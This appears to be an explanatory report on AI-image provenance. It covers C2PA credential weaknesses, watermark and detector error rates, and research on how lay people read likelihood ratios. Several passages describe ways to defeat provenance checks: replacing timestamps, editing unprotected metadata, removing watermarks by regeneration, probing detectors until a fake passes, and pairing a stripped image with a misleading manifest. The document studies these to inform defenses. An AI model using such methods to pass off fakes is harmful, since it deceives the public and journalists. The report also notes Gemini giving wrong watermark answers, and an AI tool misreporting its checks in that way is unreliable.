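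Golaszewski and colleagues identify only two security promises in C2PA. A validator should detect tampering with the credential and changes to the protected parts of the file. They add three goals of their own: the signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with each other, and the whole file should be protected. They find that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, and advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

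Adobe's checker reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025 and the test to more than six months later, which is impossible because the paper is dated 23 April 2026. Nikon's email about the revocation went out in September 2025, and PetaPixel reported on 22 September that the images already failed a forced check. A September revocation leaves about seven months before the paper's date, so the error is in the revocation date and doesn't undermine the finding.

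C2PA made revocation checks optional partly to protect privacy. In the permitted method, a validator queries the certificate authority about one certificate, which could let the authority learn whose pictures somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend published lists of revoked certificates instead, because a validator can download a whole list without revealing which entry it needs.

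C2PA gave another reason in its security notes for version 2.0. Software can record a certificate's status when it signs, and the credential can then stay valid even if the certificate is later revoked. This makes sense if someone steals a key years after an honest photographer used it. It doesn't help with a flaw like Nikon's, because the certificate was still valid when the camera signed the pug image.

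A trusted timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data do not refer back to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that somebody can therefore replace the timestamp undetected, and the validator will show the new date without warning that it may not be the original.

This could remove the March 2024 date that shows the Padang photograph's caption is false. A replacement timestamp obtained in December 2025 would be accurate, since the file did exist then, but many readers would take it as support for the caption. A timestamp can show that a picture is too old for its caption, but not that the picture is new. C2PA allows people to add timestamps after signing, for good reasons discussed below.

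**Unprotected parts.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro placed a photograph's location outside the part of the file covered by the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location, and a conforming validator, ProofMode Verify, displayed the false one without detecting the change. C2PA permits such exclusions so that people can remove private information later, which could matter greatly to someone photographing police abuse from their own window. C2PA never promised to protect the excluded bytes, but the finding shows that it falls short of the researchers' stronger goal. A reader who sees a location beside a valid signature will naturally assume that the signature covers it. The researchers suggest additional signatures that would let people remove the data without leaving it open to alteration.

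The certificates used to sign Content Credentials expire. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to retain some election records for 22 months, so a credential can expire while officials are still required to keep the record.

The C2PA specification says the record on an ordinary camera photograph would "remain valid indefinitely", which is true only if a trusted timestamp shows that the signer signed it before the certificate expired. An offline camera can't obtain a timestamp when it takes the picture, but C2PA explains that someone can add one later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. If an archivist misses that date, the credential may fail even though the photograph is genuine.

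**Contradictory validators.** The disagreement over the pug was not unique. Golaszewski and colleagues found that conforming tools can contradict each other about whether a credential is valid, and even about whether AI generated the content. This is partly because the C2PA specification lets a validator ignore any element from a version it does not support and process the rest as if that element were not there. This keeps old software working, but one tool may skip a statement that another displays. Validators can also add their own authorities to the trust list, so two of them could disagree about the same signer while both following the rules.

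The conformance program ought to reduce such differences. C2PA says the program gives assurance that products follow the specification and meet security requirements, and that makers must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence. But Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification depends largely on what the makers report, that nobody examines the product's functionality or source code, and that there are no security requirements for validators. A legal agreement gives a company a reason to be honest about its product, but it wouldn't reveal a fault the company doesn't know about, such as the one in Nikon's multiple exposure mode.

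C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. In its own account from September 2025, which predates the analysis, C2PA defends the general design, noting that the same type of certificate has served websites and PDF signatures for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested but object to how C2PA combined the pieces. C2PA also says in the September account that it had not itself requested any independent review.

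Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA dates to December 2025, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.3 lets a signer declare which edition of the specification it followed, which should help validators interpret a record consistently, though the declaration is optional. It also extended exclusions to another method of hashing files, which moves away from protecting the whole file. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. In the June revision of their full study, whose formal analysis covers version 2.2, they still write that C2PA "does not yet provide the guarantees required for reliable deployment".

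Some of these weaknesses matter more to ordinary readers than others. False locations and misused certificates require someone who is trying to deceive, and most people who post holiday photographs aren't trying to deceive anyone. Expired certificates and inconsistent validators can affect anyone, and they mainly cause files from honest people to fail validation. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of deception unless the validator shows which check failed and why.

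### An accurate record that misleads

Young and colleagues warn about "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. An attacker can make authentic content look synthetic even when the software has no flaw and every statement in the credential is true.

Suppose a genuine photograph shows a police officer beating a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it asks an AI tool to smooth a small patch of pavement in the corner. The tool signs a truthful record that it edited the picture with AI, and a platform reads the record and labels the post "AI-modified". The label is correct about both integrity and origin, because the file hasn't changed since the tool signed it and AI did modify the picture, but many viewers will conclude that the beating never happened.

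A bare label doesn't show whether an edit changed the pavement or the officer. The credential may contain enough information to tell, because it can list the original photograph as the parent ingredient and describe the edit. For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which part of the picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the original where possible, and that social media platforms preserve those details. A reader who could see that the AI had changed only a patch of pavement would have no reason to doubt the rest of the photograph.

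## What does a watermark or AI-detector result prove, and what if nothing is found?

Many invisible watermarks store a string of bits (ones and zeros) in a picture. A decoder reads a string of the same length from the picture being checked and counts how many bits match the watermark's. It gets a string from every picture, marked or not, so the people who run the checker have to decide how many matching bits count as a detection.

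### How a score becomes an answer

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. On average, 50.2% of the bits matched the watermark in 500 unmarked pictures, about what chance would produce, and 99.9% matched in 500 marked pictures. The researchers set their detection threshold at 75% (192 bits), halfway between chance and a perfect match.

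A lower threshold finds more damaged marks but also raises more false alarms. Suppose heavy editing leaves only 160 correct bits in a marked picture. A checker that requires 192 correct bits misses the mark, and one that requires 147 finds it. If the bits in unmarked pictures behaved exactly like coin tosses, fewer than one such picture in a trillion would reach 192, but about one in 100 would reach 147.

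The bits a decoder reads from real pictures don't behave exactly like coin tosses. In *SynthID-Image*, Google's account of its own watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn that formulas based on coin tosses can mislead. They set the threshold by running the decoder on large numbers of unmarked pictures.

A small trial is not enough to set a detector's false alarm rate reliably. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked images to choose thresholds meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. On 500 fresh images, five of the methods had rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. One percent of 100 images is a single image, so each threshold depended almost entirely on the one or two highest scores. At 3.4%, a hit's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly it supports the presence of a watermark, is less than a third of what the tool's designers would expect.

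Gowal and colleagues also describe a way to allow for a third answer, "unsure". They collect n unmarked pictures and count how many of them, k, score at least as high as the picture somebody wants to check. They then calculate:

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If the checker counts a score as evidence of a mark only when p is 0.001 or less, it will wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in 1,000, provided that the collection resembles the pictures people submit. The collection must contain at least 999 unmarked pictures, because k cannot be less than zero and p therefore cannot fall below 1 / (n + 1). A second test checks whether the score is unusually low compared with those of marked pictures. If the score fits both groups or neither, the result is inconclusive. Using both tests lets a company limit false alarms and missed marks, but some users get no answer.

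### What a SynthID hit shows

By October 2025 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. The error rates that Gowal and colleagues published are for SynthID-O, a version for Google's partners. They marked 10,000 photographs, altered them in 30 everyday ways, such as rotating them or adding text, and set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be wrongly flagged. The decoder found the mark in 99.98% of the altered pictures. When the team combined several alterations at their harshest settings, the decoder found the mark in 98.06% of the pictures, compared with 56% for the best competing method.

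With those error rates, a hit would be about 1,000 times as likely if the encoder had marked the file as if it hadn't. That is very strong evidence, but Google ran the tests itself, and the paper gives no equivalent figures for the version in Google's own products. The tests also used the kinds of alterations that ordinary users make, so they don't show how well the mark resists deliberate removal.

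The encoder adds the watermark after the image generator has finished, and it can mark any picture. The 10,000 test pictures were ordinary photographs, and the decoder found the mark in nearly all of them after the encoder had added it. A hit therefore shows that a particular company's system processed the file, but not how much of the picture is synthetic. If one person uses Google's AI to remove a lamppost from a holiday photograph and another uses it to generate a whole scene, both files can carry the same mark.

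Google and OpenAI describe a hit in different words. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows the message on Google's public website: "SynthID was detected: This media was made with Google AI." On its help page for the Gemini app, Google is more careful, saying that a hit means its AI created or edited "all or part" of the content. OpenAI says its checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" a file, which is the most accurate wording of the three. However, on a separate help page, OpenAI tells users that a picture with either of its signals "was generated by OpenAI tools". It also warns there that a hit does not confirm that the picture is accurate, unedited, legally owned or in its correct context.

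Checkers can be more specific about video. Google gives the example reply "SynthID detected within the audio between 10-20 secs" from Gemini. A viewer who gets that reply about a politician's speech has reason to doubt the voice in those ten seconds, although Google cautions on its help page that the watermark may not be present throughout them.

Two weeks after Google opened its detector to the public, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not. They could be mistaken because, as Young and colleagues point out, some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realizing it. But Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that it found something to correct in the detection or the wording.

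Errors can also arise after the decoder has run, which limits how much a hit can prove, however accurate the decoder is. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes tests by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, which uploaded two files to Gemini in the same chat and asked about each. Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. It therefore reported no watermark in a watermarked AI image checked after a real photograph, and reported a watermark in a real photograph checked after an AI image. Google told Lead Stories in July 2026 that it had fixed the fault. In January, The Intercept (2026) had received contradictory answers from Gemini about a single doctored photograph that the White House had posted.

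### What an AI detector can add

Developers train an AI detector on photographs and AI-generated pictures, and the detector estimates which group a new picture more closely resembles. Its error rate depends on whether the training examples included pictures from the generator in use, and on how the file has been changed since the picture was made.

Young and colleagues "speculate" that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody has altered the file to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse. In a 2025 study they cite, such tools scored below 70% on a difficult set of pictures from leading AI generators. Deliberate attacks can leave some detectors catching fewer than 70% of deepfakes, and sometimes fewer than 30%. Detectors also have more trouble with pictures in which AI has filled in or extended only part of the scene. In Microsoft's experiments,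 training a detector on examples of an attack cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 2%, but a new kind of attack would require new training.

An accuracy figure alone doesn't determine how strong a hit is as evidence. Suppose a developer tests a detector on equal numbers of AI pictures and photographs and finds it 95% accurate. It may have caught every AI picture and wrongly flagged 10% of the photographs, so the likelihood ratio for a hit is 10. Or it may have missed 10% of the AI pictures and flagged no photographs, which would make a hit close to conclusive. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found the detector firm ScamAI advertising "95.3% detection accuracy". A user can't tell from that figure whether the errors were missed AI pictures or wrongly flagged photographs.

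Some photographs are also more likely than others to cause false alarms. The head of ZeroGPT, another detector company, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all make its tool flag real images as AI-generated. He added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. A false alarm rate from tests on ordinary photographs would therefore understate the risk for a blurred picture of an air strike, where a mistake could also do more harm.

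Even a correct detector result can mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a close imitation of a real photograph, runs the imitation through a detector, and presents the "AI-made" result as evidence against the original. Anyone relying on a detector result should therefore make sure that the tool checked the exact file in question.

Young and colleagues also warn that as detectors improve, people trust them more, so the remaining errors become more persuasive, particularly when a detector labels a fake as real. Suppose one detector misses 30 fakes in 100 and a fifth of viewers believe its clean results, while a better one misses 2 and nine-tenths of viewers believe it. Each missed fake now convinces more than four times as many people. But if every viewer sees all 100 fakes, the average number that a clean result convinces them are real still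 falls from 6 to 1.8, so the warning is not a reason to prefer a worse detector.

The warning is more serious when a propagandist can choose which fake to publish. With unlimited access to a detector that misses 2% of fakes, a propagandist could make variations until one passed, which might take about 50 attempts, and then post it with the clean result. Young and colleagues therefore recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries, and withholding the detector's confidence score, which would show attackers how close they were to passing.

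Attackers can use the same kind of trial and error on public watermark checkers. Young and colleagues want companies to use several watermarks or separate keys before they open a checker to everyone. Gemini's limit of about ten image checks a day slows an attacker with one account, but an attacker could get around it by using many accounts.

Detectors remain useful because they can provide evidence about files that carry no provenance signal. For a fake made with an open model that anyone can download and modify, a detector may be the only automatic check available. Young and colleagues recommend detectors mainly for forensic experts, who know how the tools fail and can compare the result with other evidence.

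### When the checker finds nothing

A watermark checker and a C2PA validator would find nothing in the flood video from the Nepalese villager's old phone. They would also find nothing in a fake flood video from an AI model that doesn't mark its output, so the blank results don't show which video is real.

Many generators still do not mark their output adequately. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. These are shares of generators, and the share of AI images that carry marks could be much higher if the most popular generators mark their output. The survey also predates OpenAI's decision to add SynthID to its images, announced in May in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). But users of open models may be able to turn the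 marking off, as Nemecek and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion XL, which produced their test images.

Companies that watermark their output don't mark all of it. According to Gowal and colleagues, a system may skip nearly uniform images, where a watermark would be hard to hide. Google's help page lists simple or abstract content and very small edits as common reasons for an unclear result. OpenAI's images from before May 2026 have no SynthID mark.

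A checker can also find nothing because it doesn't recognize another company's marks. Gemini and OpenAI's checker each recognize only their own company's SynthID marks. Google's public website covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). Apple's models will follow "soon", according to Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026). If a ChatGPT picture's mark is intact, OpenAI's checker and Google's website should therefore find it, but Gemini should find nothing.

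When Gemini finds no watermark in an image, it may guess from visual clues whether AI made it. TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made* describes a test in which Gemini found no watermark in a ChatGPT picture but correctly guessed that it was AI-made. A user could easily mistake that guess for the result of the watermark check.

Signals, especially C2PA metadata, can also disappear after someone adds them. In an appendix to their report, Young and colleagues shared one AI image with Content Credentials on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared only after the person posting the image chose one. This doesn't establish whether those four platforms deleted the record, and a test of one image is more a demonstration than an audit. But if the uploader hadn't chosen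 a label, viewers there might have seen none, even though the AI company had signed the file correctly.

A determined person can remove a watermark too. One way is to have another AI model redraw the picture, which keeps the scene but removes the hidden pattern. The winners of a 2024 competition removed a range of watermarks this way with little loss of quality, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that a broad class of invisible watermarks can be removed. Google tested SynthID against weaker versions of this attack. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive.

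The absence of a camera signature is even less informative. Young and colleagues list only a few recent camera models that can sign photographs, and they expect a full provenance check to find nothing for most files until C2PA is more common.

Google and OpenAI disagree about what it means when a check finds nothing. Google says on its help page that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the content, but acknowledges there that the mark may be undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI says it won't draw a definitive conclusion from such a result, because signals can be lost. OpenAI's position is better for a picture that has passed through several accounts and apps.

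Finding no watermark can be good evidence when the file's history is known. Suppose a politician says a rival made an embarrassing clip last week with Google's video tool, and a journalist gets the original file from the person who recorded it. If the clip had come straight from Google's tool, a checker would very probably find the watermark, so finding none counts heavily against the politician's story.

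### When signals agree and when they conflict

Companies can link several signals. Young and colleagues imagine an AI company that signs each picture on a secure server, watermarks it, and stores its fingerprint. The watermark and the fingerprint both lead to a copy of the signed manifest in the company's database. A validator checks all three signals. Each may match, fail to match or be unavailable, and Young and colleagues list 60 possible combinations of results.

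Twenty of the 60 give high confidence. In 16 of these, the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches the file. In the other four, the file's manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This second route can work when somebody has deleted or replaced the manifest without changing the picture.

Both routes to a high-confidence result require the file to match a signed hash exactly. If it does, the paper counts the result as high-confidence even when the validator can't read a watermark or find a fingerprint. A readable watermark and a matching fingerprint together are not enough without the hash match. For example, a screenshot of an AI picture may still have a readable watermark, but it can no longer match the hash, so its result is low-confidence.

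"High confidence" here means that the file and the company's statements about it are unchanged since signing. But for a reader who only wants to know whether AI was involved, the watermark in the screenshot may be very strong evidence. Young and colleagues would nevertheless not show low-confidence results to the general public. The 20 in 60 figure counts combinations, so it doesn't mean that a third of files would pass.

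The list, which is admittedly incomplete, omits an important case in which a file has a valid, matching manifest but its watermark leads to a different manifest. The procedure could miss this conflict because it doesn't require checking the watermark once the manifest validates.

Nemecek and colleagues show how easily such a conflict can arise. They generated 500 AI images, watermarked them with Pixel Seal, and attached a manifest stating that a program called PhotoEditor had edited them. The manifest left out the field that would have disclosed their AI origin. This required no forgery, because C2PA does not require signers to fill in that field. The public Content Credentials Verify site showed one of the images as AI-generated when it carried an honest manifest and as edited by a human when it carried the misleading one. The researchers had made the signing certificate themselves, so the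 site warned that its issuer was not recognized. A certificate from a recognized issuer would have removed that warning.

Their solution is a joint check. It asks whether the file has a valid manifest, whether the manifest discloses AI, and whether the watermark score is above the 75% threshold. A valid manifest that doesn't mention AI, together with an AI watermark, counts as a contradiction. The researchers tried this on 3,500 images:

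| Signals in the file | Images | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No manifest, no watermark | 500 | 100% |
| Watermark only | 500 | 100% |
| Watermark and honest manifest | 500 | 100% |
| Watermark and misleading manifest | 500 | 100% |
| The same, after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot | 1,500 | 100% |

The perfect score is limited evidence because none of the cases was close. Even after the alterations, every marked image kept at least 90% of its watermark bits, far above the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one, unusually robust watermark and did not test the systems that platforms use to moderate content. The 500 unmarked images were also AI-made, so the test included no genuine photographs. Finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7%, and the rate for photographs might be different.

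Someone can defeat the joint check by removing the watermark before signing the picture. Only the misleading manifest then remains, and the scheme classifies the picture as "Authenticated Content". Nemecek and colleagues consider this failure arguably more dangerous than the contradiction, because comparing the two signals cannot reveal it.

The term "authenticated fake", used for a picture with contradictory signals, goes further than the evidence. It would also cover a real picture that a photographer retouched with AI and then exported from a program that doesn't record the AI edit. It would even cover a real photograph to which someone had added a forged watermark and a new signature. A journalist who finds such a conflict should ask for the original file before deciding which signal to believe.

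## Do ordinary people understand statements about the strength of evidence?

In the earlier worked example, a watermark hit was about 39 times as likely for a picture made by AI as for one that wasn't. The company behind the checker could show users that number or a phrase such as "moderate support". Forensic scientists have long faced the same choice when they write for courts, and psychologists have tested how people respond to each.

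Some forensic reports don't say how strong the evidence is. An examiner may write that a footwear mark "could have come from" a suspect's shoe, which would be true whether one shoe in two or one in 10,000 could have made it. *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), a primer for lawyers, links ambiguous wording to miscarriages of justice.

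### The European verbal scale

A verbal scale assigns a fixed phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) included one in its 2015 guideline as an example for laboratories to adapt. Each step can be worded either as how strongly the findings support one hypothesis over its rival, or as how much more probable the findings are if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

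| Likelihood ratio | Support for the hypothesis over its rival | Probability of the findings if the hypothesis is true, compared with its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no difference |
| 2 to 10 | weak | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong | far more probable |
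| 1,000,000 and above | extremely strong | exceedingly more probable |

ENFSI wants the examiner to calculate the ratio before looking up the phrase. If the ratio is below 1, the examiner inverts it and swaps the two hypotheses. A watermark hit with a ratio of 39 would provide "moderate support" for the view that AI made the picture. In the same example, a clean result was about 20 times as likely if the company's own AI had not made the picture, which is moderate support for that narrower claim. For AI in general, the clean result favored a non-AI origin by a ratio of only 1.6, which falls between the first two rows. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a review of the experiments, closes this gap by treating every ratio between 0.5 and 2 as no support.

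The arguments for using words instead of numbers are mostly practical. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) describes how forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne weighed them. Examiners in many fields have little data, and an exact number can suggest a calculation that nobody made. People also tend to prefer hearing about uncertainty in words. And an examiner who writes that the findings "support" a hypothesis is less likely to mistakenly state how probable the hypothesis is.

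Marquis and colleagues nevertheless advise against giving the phrase without the number, because people can't combine phrases. If two independent tests each provide moderate support, their combined ratio could be anything from 100 to 10,000, which covers both "moderately strong" and "strong". The phrases also don't distinguish between very large ratios, so two million gets the same description as two billion.

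The boundaries between these categories are conventions. A ratio of 500 is moderately strong support on ENFSI's example scale but strong support on the Lausanne scale. The error rates that Google published for SynthID-O give a ratio of 999.8, so a hit would provide "moderately strong" support on ENFSI's scale, and a slightly lower false alarm rate would make it "strong". ENFSI cautions that the difference between 999 and 1,001 is trivial.

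A low rating on the scale can also make useful evidence sound worthless. Marquis and colleagues discuss a disputed signature where the findings were about ten times as probable if a stranger had signed as if Mr Jones had. On their scale, this counts as weak or limited support. But if the chance that a stranger signed was 10% based on the other evidence, these findings would raise it to about 53%.

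### English judges and formulas

English courts have discouraged asking jurors to calculate the strength of evidence. In R v Adams, a rape case, the prosecution relied on a DNA profile that it said one man in 200 million would share. The other evidence favored Adams. The victim did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A defense expert showed the jurors how to assign numbers to that evidence and combine it with the DNA match using Bayes' theorem. The jury convicted Adams, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 1996 and said jurors should weigh evidence with common sense, without a formula. A second jury also heard about the theorem and convicted him. The court dismissed his second appeal and again discouraged using the theorem.

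R v T (2010) concerned a shoe mark in a murder case. The examiner used a formula to reach a ratio of about 100 and reported "moderate" support without showing the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that the data on the frequency of different shoes were too uncertain for such a formula. Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an infamous misunderstanding of likelihood ratios. The court's complaint about the hidden calculation was fair, but removing the number doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the examiner still needs some idea of how common the shoe is to choose the word "moderate".

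The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* describes the British system as strongly attached to lay people's ordinary reasoning, but official practice has moved toward ratios. *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, the guidance for England and Wales, says experts' evaluative conclusions typically take the form of a likelihood ratio, "either numerical or descriptive". The objection in Adams rests partly on an assumption about what jurors can follow, which experiments can test.

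### Do people respond to the strength of the evidence?

Researchers measure understanding in several ways, and a format that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Sensitivity means giving more weight to stronger evidence. What psychologists call orthodoxy means changing one's mind by the amount Bayes' theorem prescribes. Coherence means avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy.

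Experimenters measure orthodoxy, or how closely people follow Bayes' theorem, by asking participants for the odds of guilt before and after the expert's testimony and dividing the second answer by the first. The result is the participant's effective likelihood ratio. A mock juror whose odds of guilt move from 1 to 4 to even has treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 4. If the expert gave a ratio of 1,000, the juror's odds moved much less than the theorem requires.

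Morrison and colleagues found 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants, often alongside other formats. Eleven of them tested whether people give more weight to stronger evidence, and people usually did, whether the expert used ratios, match probabilities or phrases. This was an easy test, because most of the experiments compared only two strengths that were very far apart. In a 2023 experiment that used five strengths, people gave similar answers for ratios of 5 and 55, and similar answers for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort evidence into "weak" and "strong", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450.

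Some people also rank numbers in the wrong order. In *Perceived strength of forensic scientists reporting statements about source conclusions* (2018), participants chose which of two statements they thought was stronger. Among those who compared two match probabilities, 18% chose "1 in 100,000" over the stronger "1 in 10 million".

The most detailed comparison of formats comes from Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*. They recruited 541 American adults online to read about a sexual assault. The victim couldn't identify the suspect, who had a credible alibi. Participants first gave a verdict on the assumption that forensic tests had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty. They then learned that either DNA on a bathroom faucet or a print on a freshly waxed floor was consistent with the suspect or his shoe. The expert expressed the strength of this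 evidence in one of three formats, at one of two levels:

| Format | Weaker evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 1 million |
| Verbal phrase | moderate support | very strong support |

After this testimony, 24.1% of those who read about DNA voted guilty, compared with 9.9% of those who read about the shoeprint. The stronger evidence produced significantly more guilty verdicts only when the expert gave match probabilities. Participants who estimated the odds of guilt responded to the strength of DNA evidence in every format, but to the strength of shoeprint evidence only when they saw match probabilities. For those who answered on a 17-step scale, the format made no significant difference. In this experiment, participants were therefore most sensitive to the strength of the evidence when they saw match probabilities,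 but this advantage depended on how Thompson and Newman asked the question.

### Why people seem to undervalue evidence

No format led people to change their minds by close to the right amount. Nine of the reviewed papers measured agreement with Bayes' theorem, and with one doubtful exception, the average effective ratio was weaker than the one the expert gave. When the expert gave a ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten. Charts for converting probabilities did not help much either. In one study, an expert gave jurors a ratio of 25, and the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9 without a chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with one.

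People may understand statements about the strength of evidence better than these results suggest. If participants must answer with whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest effective ratio they can express is 9,801. Seven of the papers also asked about guilt, although the expert's ratio concerned only the source of the trace. A juror could accept that the DNA was the suspect's and still doubt that the suspect committed the crime.

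People may also have good reasons to discount the expert's number. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely it was that a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence would incriminate an innocent man. They put the answers into an extended version of the earlier formula for laboratory error. With c as the chance of a coincidental match, e as the chance of a false report and f as the chance of a frame-up, the ratio is:

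1 / [f + (1 − f) × (c + e × (1 − c))]

If c is one in a million but e and f are each one in 1,000, the ratio is about 500. A juror with those beliefs would be right to treat a reported "one million" as 500. On the 17-step scale, participants gave DNA evidence about as much weight as their own estimates of error implied, but they gave shoeprint evidence less. Those who wrote down odds had a median effective ratio of only 1.5, although their estimates of error implied about 98. Thompson and Newman suggest that people find it easier to tick a box marked "999,999 chances in 1 million" than to think of such a number themselves. Morrison and colleagues reply that participants may have simply picked a position on the scale without paying attention to the numbers. On either view, how much people appear to undervalue the evidence depends heavily on the answer format.

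### When "weak support" backfires

*The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, mock jurors given a ratio of 4.5 correctly thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but those given the equivalent phrase, "weak or limited" support, thought him less likely to be guilty. Reading weak support for one side as support for the other is called the weak evidence effect.

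A second paper, in 2014, measured how common the mistake was. The team gave 404 people a short account of a burglary trial. Among those who saw only the phrase for weak evidence, 64% made the mistake. This fell to 32% when the expert also gave the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges, and to 13% when the expert gave only the number. Among those who saw a mark on a line between the two hypotheses, it was 38%. Numbers clearly led to fewer mistakes than phrases, although a few of the mistakes may have come from people who weren't paying attention.

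One plausible explanation is that jurors expect the prosecution to present its best evidence. If its expert offers only "weak" support, they may infer that the case is poor. In the 2013 experiments, the effect did not appear when the weak evidence favored the defense, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

ENFSI tells examiners to add a comment wherever readers might misunderstand "weak support". Marquis and colleagues suggest splitting the conclusion into two sentences, one naming the hypothesis that the findings support and another describing that support as weak. They also recommend that experts state what a result does not mean, for example that it does not make it probable that a stranger signed the disputed document. The two-sentence version is sensible, but they only hope it will work and report no experiment on it. There is better evidence for showing readers the whole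 scale, although Marquis and colleagues recommend leaving it out of reports because it encourages readers to compare their case with others.

### Does any format prevent the prosecutor's fallacy?

Thompson and Newman also showed participants incorrect interpretations of the testimony and asked whether they were correct. Two of these confused the probability of the evidence with the probability that the trace came from the suspect. A 2021 study by Bali and others used a similar test with a single statement. The shares of people who accepted a fallacious statement as correct were:

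| What the expert gave | Thompson and Newman, at least one of two statements | Bali and others, one statement |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 86% | 93% |
| Match probability | 78% | 74% |
| Verbal phrase | 26% | 84% |

Ratios did worst in both studies, but the results for phrases differed sharply. The low figure of 26% may be partly due to the test itself. Thompson and Newman's incorrect statements contained numbers, but the verbal group had heard no numbers from the expert, so they could reject the statements as unfamiliar. In the other groups, people may have accepted a statement because it sounded like the testimony. For instance, 91% of the likelihood-ratio group accepted the incorrect statement that most closely resembled the expert's words.

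The fallacy was much rarer when researchers inferred it from people's own estimates. In one study with former jurors and people from jury pools, about 2% of those given a match probability and 8% of those given the equivalent ratio gave the answer that the fallacy would produce. The expert in that study had worded the match probability to try to prevent the mistake, so the comparison slightly favors that format. People may agree with a fallacy when somebody suggests it, even if they wouldn't reason that way on their own.

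People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Thompson and Newman's participants rated their understanding of the forensic evidence at 6.03 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, but nearly two-thirds then accepted at least one of the two fallacious statements. Almost half accepted a statement of the defense attorney's fallacy.

*Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested whether an explanation helps by showing participants videos of an expert witness who gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. In some versions, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio means. Among participants who heard the explanation, 31 of 232 (13%) gave answers that matched the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 47 of 272 (17%) of those who did not. Only 7 people with the explanation and 2 without it clearly updated their odds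 by the correct amount.

These counts leave out people who started from even odds and ended with odds equal to the ratio, because for them the fallacy and Bayes' theorem give the same answer. The explanation's first example also began with even odds, so it may have taught people that the ratio is the answer. The difference of four percentage points could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a modest benefit, a reduction of about ten points. After hearing the explanation, most people were still far from the correct calculation.

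Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. None of the studies they reviewed tested the wording in the right-hand column of ENFSI's scale, such as "much more probable if", which keeps the logical form of a likelihood ratio, unlike "strong support". They recommend that future experiments concentrate on numerical ratios, perhaps with a phrase added, and advise against giving phrases alone. Their reason is partly theoretical, since a phrase has no definite meaning until somebody ties it to a range of numbers.

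### From the jury box to the feed

A juror may hear days of evidence and argument, whereas a person scrolling through a feed may give a label a second.

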